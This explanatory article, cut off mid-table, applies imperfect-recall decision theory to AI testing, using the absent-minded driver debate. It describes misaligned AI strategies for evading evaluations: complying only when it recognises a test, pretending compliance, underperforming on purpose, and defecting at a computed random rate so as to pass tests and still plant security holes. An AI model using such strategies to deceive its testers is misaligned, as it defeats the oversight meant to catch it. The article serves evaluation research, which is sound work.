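# Decision theory for an AI that cannot tell testing from deployment

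## Why an AI that cannot recognise a test is like an agent that forgets

Developers usually test an AI system to predict how it will behave in use, and they release it only if it behaves acceptably. That prediction becomes doubtful if the system may have its own aims and may recognise that it is being tested. A small body of work in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given its aims and beliefs) and game theory (the study of agents whose choices affect one another) covers the case where the system cannot tell a test from real use. The system must then act the same way in both, which puts it formally in the position of a decision maker who forgets what has already happened. Game theorists have known about forgetful decision makers since the 1950s, though for decades most of them left such cases out of their theories. Most of the work applying these ideas to AI testing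 dates from 2023 onwards.

An *episode* is one occasion on which the AI receives a task and acts, either in a test or in deployment (real use). In each episode the AI can *comply* by doing what the tester wants, or *defect* by doing what a misaligned agent prefers and the tester would reject. The tester runs N tests and, if the AI complies in all of them, deploys it for M further episodes.

### What a clean record proves

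*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it wants to plant security holes. Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has a 1% chance of planting a hole in each task, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, about 0.00004, so a clean record would lower the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

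The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a fixed 1% rate of defection. A strategic assistant chooses its own rate, and if it recognises tests, it can choose never to defect in them and to defect as often as it likes in deployment. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then both certain to pass, so after 1,000 clean tests the company's odds are still even. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call such a test worthless because it neither separates misaligned systems from aligned ones nor restrains the misaligned ones after release. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode for as long as the test lasted.

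The argument holds only if the AI is strategic, can recognise tests, and cares only about what happens in deployment. An AI that also cared about outcomes inside a simulation would sometimes defect there and give itself away. Kovařík and colleagues note that even when all three conditions hold, a test can still establish a minimum level of ability, since an assistant that writes secure code in a test is evidently able to write it. The AI may underperform on purpose, though, so the test cannot show the most it can do.

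Current models meet the recognition condition at least in part. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

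It is less clear whether models act on what they recognise. In a quick and admittedly tentative experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% against 53%). At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that stating that an agent was under evaluation produced no significant change, and that their six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. A model must recognise a test to use the Volkswagen strategy, but a model that recognises a test need not follow that strategy.

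### Removing the clues and the memory

If recognising the test ruins it, the tester can try to keep the AI from recognising it. Chen and colleagues propose making the test episodes and the real ones look identical, and also denying the AI any memory of earlier episodes. To remove memory, the tester can either run several identical copies side by side or run one system repeatedly, resetting it to its initial state each time.

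To keep an AI from recognising the real task, a tester has to both make the tests look like it and erase the AI's memory between tasks. An AI that remembers earlier episodes can count them, however alike they look, and if it knows that there are N tests, it knows that episode N + 1 is real. (The tester could also draw the number of tests at random, a variant that Chen and colleagues analyse separately.) An AI without memory can still recognise the real task if that task has some feature that no test reproduces. Erasing memory between tasks would be bizarre for a person but is routine for software. A language model that begins every conversation from the same state already has no memory of earlier ones, unless someone gives it a place to keep notes.

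An AI system can forget a test that its deployed copy never took, if we treat the system as an organisation. The game theorist John Isbell suggested this kind of reading in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act at different moments and follow one set of instructions. In AI testing, the agents are instances of one system, and the instructions are its policy. If one instance knew that an episode had taken place and how it went, but a later instance does not, the organisation has forgotten it. Piccione and Rubinstein add that imperfect recall does not require psychological memory loss. A driver with a perfect picture of every intersection in mind may still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth.

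### A tree with one test

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, a 2025 paper on games with interchangeable players, gives a simple example. An AI can either invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the AI, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the AI once in simulation. If the AI steals there, the user never hands over the money and the AI gets 0.

```
TEST
 ├─ steal  →  no deployment: 0
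 └─ invest →  DEPLOYMENT
               ├─ steal  →  3
               └─ invest →  1
```

Each point where the tree branches or ends is a *node*. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart, so a policy must give the same instruction at every node in it. If the AI could recognise the test, each of its two decision nodes would be its own information set, and the AI would invest in the test, steal in deployment and collect 3. The remedy puts both nodes in one information set, so the AI can no longer follow that policy.

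*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having *perfect recall* if any two decision nodes in the same information set have the same record of the information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took there. The test and deployment nodes are in the same information set, but the record is empty at the test node and at the deployment node shows that the AI has already been in this information set and invested. The AI therefore has *imperfect recall*, meaning that it has lost information it once had. A poker player who cannot see the other hands is in a different situation, because the player never had that information.

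The AI's forgetting is also extreme. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a footballer who picks a side for her penalty before the whistle, then picks again just before the kick, when she can no longer remember her first choice. She still knows she is at the later decision, but the AI cannot tell which decision it is at. Its two indistinguishable nodes lie on a single path through the tree, one leading to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition *absentmindedness*.

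### One coin toss or many

With both nodes in one information set, two fixed policies remain. Always stealing earns 0 and always investing earns 1. The AI can do better by choosing at random, but only if it randomises in the right way.

A *mixed strategy* randomises once, before the first episode, to choose the whole policy. For example, the AI might choose with probability 3/4 to invest in every episode, and otherwise to steal in every episode. A *behavioural strategy* randomises again each time the AI acts. Let q be the probability that the AI complies, which here means investing, in any one episode. With q = 3/4, the two methods compare as follows.

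| Course of events | Payoff | One toss for the whole policy | A new toss in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals in the test | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Invests in the test, steals in deployment | 3 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Invests in both | 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| Expected payoff | | 3/4 | 9/8 |

A single toss cannot produce the sequence the AI most wants, because one result governs both episodes. Its expected payoff is an average of the fixed policies' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the better of them. If the AI tosses afresh in each episode, it sometimes gets the sequence it wants. With q = 3/4, the best value, its expected payoff is 9/8, which is more than either fixed policy earns. The tester also does better than it would against an AI that recognised the test, which would steal for certain. It catches the AI that tosses afresh in the test with probability 1/4 and suffers a theft with probability 3/16.

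The choice between the two methods makes no difference to an agent that never forgets. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives each outcome the same probability, and vice versa. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) gives the textbook account. Both directions of this equivalence fail in the tree above.

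An agent could try to turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all its coin tosses in advance, one for each information set, and looking up the result on arrival. If it visits each information set at most once, this gives the same distribution of outcomes as tossing on arrival. The absentminded AI visits its only information set twice, so it would use the same result both times instead of tossing again.

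Conversely, to imitate a mixed strategy with a behavioural one, the agent asks at each information set which of the possible plans could have brought it there, and chooses each action as often as those plans prescribe it. Under perfect recall this gives one set of probabilities per information set, because the same plans lead to every node in it. In this tree, different plans lead to the two nodes. Suppose the mixed strategy is half "always invest" and half "always steal". Both plans reach the test, but only "always invest" reaches deployment, so the agent would have to invest half the time in the test and every time in deployment. A behavioural strategy has to use a single value of q at both nodes, so it cannot match this.

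Of the two methods, fresh tosses are appropriate for a tested AI, because carrying the result of a single toss from the test into deployment would require a channel between episodes. That would be a form of memory, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out for forgetful players in general. The tosses must be independent, because two copies using the same random seed and seeing the same prompt would act alike and would in effect be playing a mixed strategy.

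Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed policy only if the agent is absentminded. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, take this as a reason to model a tested AI as forgetful rather than merely ill-informed, since an ill-informed agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising. Even an absentminded agent does not always gain by it. Whether it does depends on how much it values a deployment episode in which it complies. We write u for this value, on a scale where defecting in a deployment episode is worth 1 and not being deployed is worth 0. In the investment example, u is 1/3.

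### Planning and acting

With the tree's payoffs, a policy that invests with probability q earns an expected q² × 1 + q(1 − q) × 3, or 3q − 2q². This is its value at the *planning stage*, before the first episode, when the agent compares whole policies. The formula has a squared term because one path passes through the same information set twice. Each further test would raise the highest power by one, since the AI would have to comply in that test too before the user deployed it. Further deployment episodes would only multiply the whole payoff by their number. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan under imperfect recall amounts, in general, to maximising a polynomial, a problem for which no efficient general method is known, though school calculus is enough when there is only one probability to choose.

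A deployed system, however, reasons inside an episode, if it reasons at all. At this *action stage* it must consider whether it is being tested, a question that did not arise before. Stealing forfeits the deployment if this is the test and gains 2 if it is not. The probability of each case depends on how often the AI steals, since an AI that steals often will seldom reach deployment. Under perfect recall the difference between the two stages doesn't matter, because a plan that was best at the outset remains best at every step. Piccione and Rubinstein used the example of a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart to show that the plan may not remain best for an absentminded agent. Chen and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent chooses consistently.

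### What the model takes for granted

The AI in this model knows or can infer how many tests there are, what the tester will do with the results, and what each outcome is worth. The only thing it does not know is where it is in the tree. Its goals stay the same from one episode to the next, and it has no external memory, such as a file in which the tested copy could leave a message for the deployed one.

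None of this requires consciousness or even deliberation. Kovařík and colleagues require only that the system behave as if it reasoned strategically, which the Volkswagen software did. Selection can produce the same result without any designer intending it. Farmers miss weeds that happen to resemble a crop, so over generations the weeds come to look like the crop. Researchers breeding digital organisms tried to suppress fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes, and ended up with organisms that replicated fast in all the others.

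The assumptions about the test are more fragile. The model assumes that the AI cannot distinguish test episodes from deployment at all, which Kovařík and colleagues call the optimistic scenario. If deployment sometimes contains a clue that no test could contain, a misaligned AI may do best to comply until it sees one, and running more tests would not catch an AI that does this.

In the model, the tested and deployed systems are also exact copies, so one value of q applies to both. This may not hold if a developer retrains the system after testing or gives it new instructions. The difference matters in the investment example. If the two episodes were replaced by two players on one team who knew their roles, the player in the simulation could invest while the other stole, for the full payoff of 3.

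The tester must also commit to its announced rule. Suppose its tests made even a misaligned AI so well behaved that deploying it was clearly worthwhile. A tester free to reconsider would deploy the AI whatever the test results, and an AI that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues find that without commitment the tester can still screen out misaligned systems but loses the benefit of disciplining them.

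Finally, the tester must notice every defection and must not mistake an honest error for one. Kovařík and colleagues relax the first requirement by giving the AI a third action, *pretend*, which looks the same to the tester as complying but serves the AI's own aims better. A misaligned AI with this option never complies, so passing every test shows only that it avoided the defections the tester could see.

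## The absent-minded driver and the two stages of reasoning

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while he is in the bar.

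```
FIRST EXIT
 ├─ leave    →  0
 └─ continue →  SECOND EXIT
                 ├─ leave    →  4
                 └─ continue →  1
```

This is the investing AI's tree with one payoff changed. Continuing past the first exit corresponds to complying in the test, and leaving at the second exit corresponds to defecting in deployment. Defecting there is now worth four times as much as complying, instead of three, so u is 1/4.

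The driver is at the planning stage while he is in the bar. Always leaving earns him 0 and always continuing earns him 1. If he can randomise, let q be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so the policy's expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², or 4q − 3q². Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope is 4 − 6q, which is zero at q = 2/3, so his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

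### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver cannot randomise. He plans to continue, and he comes to an exit. Under his plan he passes both exits on every trip, so he thinks this is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would earn him 0 or 4, an average of 2, while sticking to the plan would earn 1, so he wants to leave. But if he leaves at any exit he reaches, he cannot have passed one already, so this must be the first exit and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan.

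Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a conflict between two principles that both look harmless. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The driver's preferences have not changed, and he always knew that he would come to an exit. The second is that a person should always take the action with the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs.

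Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let a be the driver's credence that he is at the first exit, and suppose he considers a new value of q, to use here and at any later exit. If this is the first exit, the new policy is worth 4q − 3q², just as it was in the bar. If this is the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Its expected value is

a(4q − 3q²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3q).

The slope is 7a − 3 − 6aq, so the best value of q is (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero if a is below 3/7. This agrees with the plan only if a = 1, which means the driver is certain that he has not passed an exit yet. That certainty is unjustified, because a driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 3/5 of the exits he sees are first exits. With a = 3/5 the formula gives q = 1/3, so he now wants to leave with probability 2/3 instead of the 1/3 he planned.

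At the exit, he calculates that the new policy is worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6. Yet a driver who followed the new policy from the start would average only 1, against 4/3 for the plan. Other ways of forming the credence don't remove the conflict. For example, if he split the probability of each whole trip evenly among the exits on it, a would be 2/3 and he would want q = 5/12, which still differs from the plan.

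### A driver who controls only the present choice

The journal that published the example in 1997 printed several replies alongside it. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They object to the step in which the driver picks a new q for this exit and later ones. They argue that at an exit he can decide only what to do there. He knows that he reasons the same way at both exits, but this does not give him control over what he does at the other one. In their view, he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether changing only his present choice would improve the outcome.

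Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and assumes he uses the same probability at the other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and otherwise end up at the motel, so his expected payoff from continuing is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2.

| Choice here | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected payoff |
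|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Leaving and continuing are worth the same, so he cannot gain by departing from the plan. The tie gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than, say, 1/2, but 2/3 is the only value he could settle on. If he expects to continue at the other exit with probability c, his credence in the first exit is 1/(1 + c). Leaving is then worth 4c/(1 + c), and continuing is worth (4 − 2c)/(1 + c). Continuing is better by (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), so he will want to continue for certain if c is below 2/3 and leave for certain if it is above. When c is exactly 2/3, he is indifferent and has no reason to depart from what he expects of himself.

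The numerator, 4 − 6c, is also the slope of the plan's value as the driver calculated it in the bar. A small increase in q changes the plan's value at each exit separately, in proportion to how often he reaches that exit. His credences of 3/5 and 2/5 have the same proportions, so at an exit he adds up the same effects. These effects cancel at the best plan. They would not cancel if his credence in the first exit were 2/3, since continuing would then be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the agreement for forgetful decision makers in general, and later work has relied on it. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, a 2023 paper on diagrams of games, adopts the rule that the driver controls only his current action. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses the agreement to show that a forgetful bargainer's best plan is also the best response each time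 an offer arrives.

The rule does less well if the driver has no coin. If he expects to continue at the other exit, leaving is worth 2 and continuing 1, so he leaves. If he expects to leave, he must be at the first exit, where continuing is worth 4, so he continues. Neither fixed policy is stable, although one is clearly better when he plans at the bar. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the whole exchange, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) find this version of the example the most paradoxical. They see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should assume that everyone has a randomising device.

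If the driver can flip a coin, there may be too many stable answers. Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example themselves, which *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (dadadarren, 2021) discusses at length. The road has three indistinguishable exits, worth 7, 0 and 22, and never leaving is worth 2. The best plan is to leave at once for 7. But a driver who controls only his present choice can also settle on continuing with probability 1/2 or 7/30. Judged from the start, these policies are worth 6.5 and about 6.3, and the second is worse than continuing slightly more or slightly less often.

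A driver who has settled on 1/2 may think he is better off than if he always left, because at an exit he expects 50/7, or about 7.14, instead of 7. Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, where he chooses to leave at once. dadadarren finds this ad hoc. JBlack, a commenter on the post, better explains why 7.14 should not tempt the driver. It is an average over exits seen, so a trip that reaches three exits counts three times. The trips that earn 22 are among these, so the average gives them too much weight. Each trip earns its payoff only once, and the average trip earns 6.5.

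Either way, the driver relies on the plan to choose among the stable policies. Wei Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver should not simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. This would give the right answer, but it would not explain what is wrong with the calculation that seems to favor leaving, which is what Aumann, Hart and Perry were trying to explain.

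### Two drivers in place of one

Itzhak Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on the same path, and that a problem with this feature violates basic assumptions of decision theory. He redescribes the problem with two agents, who have the same interests, in place of the driver. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them faces the first exit, and the other faces the second if the car gets that far. Each agent acts at most once and takes the other's behaviour as given.

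If one agent continues with probability b and the other with probability c, the average payoff is (4b + 4c − 6bc)/2. The agent choosing b gains by raising it if c is below 2/3 and by lowering it if c is above 2/3. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is therefore for each to continue with probability 2/3, which is the driver's original plan.

Lipman (1997) observes in *More Absentmindedness* that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as that of Aumann, Hart and Perry. The formulas confirm this. An agent whose turn has come knows that the car has reached his exit, an event with probability (1 + c)/2. His expected payoff is then (4b + 4c − 6bc)/(1 + c), the same as that of a driver who controls only the present choice.

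Lipman adds that Gilboa's version clears up another puzzle, raised by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. In the bar, the driver would accept a payoff of 4/3 to call off the trip. On the road he would refuse it because he now expects 1.6, although nothing has happened that he did not foresee. In Gilboa's version, however, each agent had a 1/6 chance of never having to act, because the other might have been placed first and left, for a payoff of 0. An agent who finds himself at an exit can rule this out, so his expectation rises from 4/3 to 1.6.

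The same change in value can occur when nobody chooses the route. In the companion note *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) describe a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two exits with probability 1/2. The passenger can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the probability of this is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, a passenger who cannot tell which exit it is gives it probability 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. If he buys at every exit, he holds two tickets on trips that get past the first exit and one on the others. This gains him $5 per trip on average, so he is right to buy at the exits even though he is also right to refuse at the start. He could have planned to do both before the trip began. A bet can therefore change value between the two stages without giving anyone a reason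 to change plans.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept Gilboa's mathematics but doubt that it describes the driver. They find it hard to believe that anyone at an exit would think of himself as one of two people, each equally likely to have been called first. The two agents can also do something the driver can't: one can always leave while the other always continues, which is an equilibrium too. Half the time the agent who leaves is at the second exit and earns 4 for both, so the average payoff is 2. The driver can never average more than 4/3. This arrangement requires each agent to know which of the two he is, and the driver has no way to tell. Two instances of an AI could do it if they carried visibly different labels, even if the tester had assigned the labels at random.

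### A new policy for this exit and later ones

Lipman describes another rule, under which the policy the driver picks at an exit applies there and at any later exit he reaches. This assumption produced the paradox, but it need not lead to endless changes of mind, because there is one policy that a driver who reasons this way will keep.

Suppose he has been continuing with probability c, so that his credence a in the first exit is 1/(1 + c). Putting this into (7a − 3)/(6a) gives his preferred new policy:

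q = 2/3 − c/2.

From c = 2/3 he moves to 1/3, as before. With the policy 1/3, he is more confident that he is at the first exit, so he moves up to 1/2. From there he moves to 5/12, then to 11/24, in ever smaller steps. The process stops when q equals c, which requires 3c/2 = 2/3, so the only stable policy is to continue with probability c = 4/9.

Evaluated from the bar, this policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 of the best plan and the 1.25 of tossing a fair coin. An AI following it in the same decision tree would comply with probability 4/9 each time, instead of 2/3. The chance that the tester catches it in the test would rise from 0.33 to 0.56, but the chance that it passes and then defects in deployment would also rise slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25. The chance that it complies throughout would fall from 0.44 to 0.20.

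A driver who could commit to a plan in the bar would not need this policy. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the reasoning behind it with a thought experiment. At each exit, the driver runs a computer program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. He then types Y to act on the result, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some fixed probability p at this exit and all later ones. If the original program computes rational behaviour, he should surely always type Y.

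Suppose the program gives 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing Y is worth 1.6, and typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p². The second figure is larger for every p between 0 and 2/3, so he should replace the supposedly rational program with almost any program that leaves more often. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 would never give him a reason to type N. (The reply prints 5/9 here, but that is the probability of leaving.)

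The experiment is less damaging to the original plan than it looks. A driver disposed to type N will type it at the first exit, so he will never reach the second exit after typing Y at the first. This means his belief that makes N attractive is false. Piccione and Rubinstein also concede that one can easily devise a test that the 4/9 policy fails. One such test lets the driver override the program at the present exit only. If he follows the 4/9 policy elsewhere, continuing now is worth about 2.15 and leaving about 1.23, so he would override the program and continue.

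### Whether a change of mind can reach the next exit

Lipman's rule requires the driver's new policy to be in force at the next exit, when he no longer remembers the current one. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, argues that in general it won't be. In his example, a woman can take 3 at once or enter a game of chance with a stake of 2. If she enters, she sees a random move, left or right with equal probability. She can then keep the 2 or gamble it on naming the move, but she will have forgotten the move by the time she has to name it. A correct answer pays 5 if the move was left and 6 if it was right, and a wrong answer pays nothing.

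Her best plan, which earns 4 on average, is to gamble only after seeing right and always to answer "right". Now suppose she sees left. If she could gamble and also change her later answer to "left", she would get 5 instead of 2. Battigalli points out that she has no means of changing the later answer. By then she will know only that she gambled, which under her plan signals that the move was right, so she will answer "right" and lose.

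He therefore proposes *constrained time consistency*. Someone who reconsiders a plan may change her present action and what she would do in situations the plan never leads to, because she would know from reaching one of those that something had changed. She must take the rest of the plan as given. The driver's plan can lead him to the second exit, and he would see nothing there to show that he had changed his mind at the first. Under this proposal, the driver can therefore change only his present choice, and the plan to continue with probability 2/3 passes. Every best plan passes, but so do some inferior ones, such as gambling only after left and always answering "left", which earns 3.5.

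Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this is the right rule for a team whose members cannot communicate, but they deny that forgetting always makes a person like such a team. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a long report but remember what he decided after reading it, and a driver might forget having seen an exit but remember a resolution he made there.

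Halpern avoids the difficulty by assuming that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit, so a = 1 and the formula gives the planned 2/3. One might justify the assumption on the grounds that a driver who wants to change his plan would have changed it at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who infers this from wanting to change his plan infers nothing from being content with it. A driver who is content with the plan could be at the second exit.

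### Which choices move together

Piccione and Rubinstein never settled on a solution. Their original paper calls commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they find some appeal both in the view that the driver controls only his present choice and in the view that he also sets a policy for later exits, and they accept neither as universally valid. They also suggest that expected payoff may be the wrong guide here, because in Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. The driver reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first.

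Aumann, Hart and Perry dismissed the idea that a driver could control his choice at the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it is just as mysterious for the driver to assume that changing his mind once tells him nothing about what he will do when the same circumstances recur. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the matter will stay unclear until there are adequate models of the algorithms players use to decide.

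The dispute is about which of the driver's other choices he may treat as changing with his present one. Aumann, Hart and Perry, like Gilboa, hold that none do, while Lipman's rule has the later ones change with it. In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) object to treating the driver as two separate agents, because both would be stages of one person with the same powers of reasoning. If one reached a different conclusion, the other probably would too.

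That argument applies to earlier choices as much as to later ones. If the driver's reasoning leads him to leave here, it would have led him to leave at an earlier exit, so the more inclined he is to leave, the more confident he should be that this is the first exit. Lipman's rule lets his later choices vary with his current one but keeps his credence about which exit he is at fixed, as though his earlier choice could not have been different. For his current choice to affect later choices but not earlier ones, something would have to carry it forward, such as a resolution that persists after he forgets making it. In an AI, this would have to be a change to the policy that survives the reset between test and deployment.

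## The best plan: when to randomise and when to behave in one fixed way

When the driver compares whole policies in the bar, nobody disputes which one is best. His difficulties begin at the exit. An AI that faces many tests also has a best plan at the planning stage, which depends only on how many tests there are and how much the AI values a deployment episode in which it complies.

### One formula for any number of tests

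Kovařík and colleagues use the same basic model as Chen and colleagues, but allow many deployment episodes instead of one. As before, the AI must comply in all N tests to reach the M deployment episodes, and it complies in every episode with the same probability q. In each deployment episode, it gets 1 for defecting and u for complying, where u is less than 1. If it fails a test, it gets 0 in total.

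The AI passes every test with probability q^N. In each deployment episode it then expects qu + (1 − q), which is the same as 1 − q(1 − u). Its expected payoff is therefore

q^N × M × [1 − q(1 − u)].

The slope of this expression is M × q^(N−1) × [N − (N + 1)(1 − u)q]. With at least one test, the bracket is positive when q is small and falls steadily as q grows, so the payoff climbs to a single peak and then declines. The peak is at q = N/((N + 1)(1 − u)). If that number is greater than 1, the payoff is still climbing when q reaches 1, and the AI does best to comply every time. The best plan is therefore

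q* = min{1, N/((N + 1)(1 − u))}.

In the driver's problem, N = M = 1 and u = 1/4, so the formula gives 2/3, as before. For the investing AI, with u = 1/3, it gives 3/4.

Chen and colleagues scale the payoffs differently. In their main case, defecting is worth R to the misaligned AI and complying is worth −1, so it would rather stay undeployed than comply. Dividing both payoffs by R puts them on the scale used here, with u = −1/R, and turns the formula into theirs, NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)).

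The best plan does not depend on M. A longer deployment gives the AI more to lose by failing a test, but it also gives it more chances to defect, and the two grow in the same proportion. An AI that expects one real task should therefore defect at the same rate as one that expects a million. The number of defections does grow with M, so M still matters to the tester. This result assumes that non-deployment is worth nothing to the AI. If the AI received a fixed reward for staying undeployed, that reward would be smaller relative to the value of a long deployment than to that of a short one, and the AI would comply more often when M was large.

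### Always defect, always comply, or randomise

The AI always defects if there are no tests, because defecting then carries no risk. If there is at least one test, always defecting earns nothing, so the best plan is either to comply every time or to randomise.

To see when complying every time is best, suppose an AI that always complies considers defecting with some tiny probability e in each episode. In deployment, it would gain e(1 − u) per episode. But it would also fail the tests with probability about Ne, which would lower its expected payoff by about Ne × u per episode. Defecting is therefore not worthwhile if Nu is at least 1 − u, or equivalently if u is at least 1/(N + 1).

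An AI with u = 0.1 gets ten times as much from defecting as from complying, yet nine tests are enough to make it always comply, in both tests and deployment. The investing AI would need two tests, and an AI with the driver's payoffs would need three. Chen and colleagues note that a single test is enough if complying is worth at least half as much as defecting. A misaligned AI that always complies passes every test, so the tester never learns that it is misaligned. Within the model this does no harm, because the AI never acts on its misalignment.

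If u is below 1/(N + 1), the AI randomises. Tewolde and colleagues, in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, illustrate absentmindedness with a problem that amounts to two tests followed by one deployment, in which defecting is worth 10 and complying 1. Here u is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 1/3 for two tests. Always complying earns 1 and always defecting earns 0, but complying with probability 20/27 (about 0.74) each time earns 1.83 on average.

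An AI that dislikes complying (one with negative u) will randomise no matter how many tests it faces. If it complies with probability 1/(1 − u) when deployed, its expected gains from defecting equal its expected losses from complying, so it has no reason to comply more often. When u = −1, the AI loses as much by complying as it gains by defecting, and the limit is one half.

Whenever the best plan is to randomise, an average deployment episode is worth 1/(N + 1) to the AI, whatever the value of u, because substituting q* into 1 − q(1 − u) gives 1 − N/(N + 1). An AI that minds complying more defects more often, which keeps this average the same but lowers its chance of passing.

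### What happens as the tester adds tests

Each additional test makes the AI more inclined to comply, but the best plans for three kinds of AI show that it does not always make the AI more likely to fail.

| Tests | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies 25%, passes 25% | complies 50%, passes 50% | complies 56%, passes 56% |
| 3 | complies 38%, passes 5% | complies 75%, passes 42% | complies 83%, passes 58% |
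| 9 | complies 45%, passes 0.08% | complies 90%, passes 39% | complies 100%, passes 100% |
| 100 | complies 49.5%, almost never passes | complies 99%, passes 37% | complies 100%, passes 100% |

Adding a test gives one more chance to catch the AI, but it also makes the AI more careful in the others. For the AI with u = −1, the extra chance outweighs the added caution because its rate of complying never exceeds one half. Chen and colleagues prove that for every negative u, the probability of passing falls with each added test and approaches zero. They call this the *screening effect*, meaning that testing separates misaligned systems from aligned ones before release.

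With u = 0.1, the extra care has the larger effect. The probability of passing falls slightly at two tests, then rises until the AI is certain to pass. A tester who adds tests to catch such an AI will catch it less often, but will deploy an AI that behaves better. Chen and colleagues call this the *disciplining effect*.

The AI with u = 0 is on the border between the two. It complies in a share N/(N + 1) of episodes, so it plans for slightly less than one defection on average over the N tests. As N grows, its chance of not defecting in any test falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, but never below it.

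A tester usually doesn't know u, so a long clean record leaves several possibilities open. After 100 passes, it is very unlikely that the AI strongly dislikes complying. It may still be aligned, or misaligned but with enough to gain from deployment that it always complies, or nearly indifferent to complying and lucky to have passed every test.

### A thousand tests and ten thousand tasks

Kovařík and colleagues apply the formula to their coding assistant, which takes 1,000 tests before the company uses it 10,000 times. They assume that the misaligned assistant is indifferent between writing secure code in deployment and not being deployed, so u = 0. Its best plan is to plant a security hole in each task with probability 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it will plant about ten holes on average in deployment.

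Other rates are worse for it. The last column below gives the probability of misalignment that a company should assign after a clean record if it started at 50% and knew the rate a misaligned assistant would use.

| Rate of defection | Chance of passing | Holes if deployed | Holes on average, counting failures as 0 | Probability of misalignment after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
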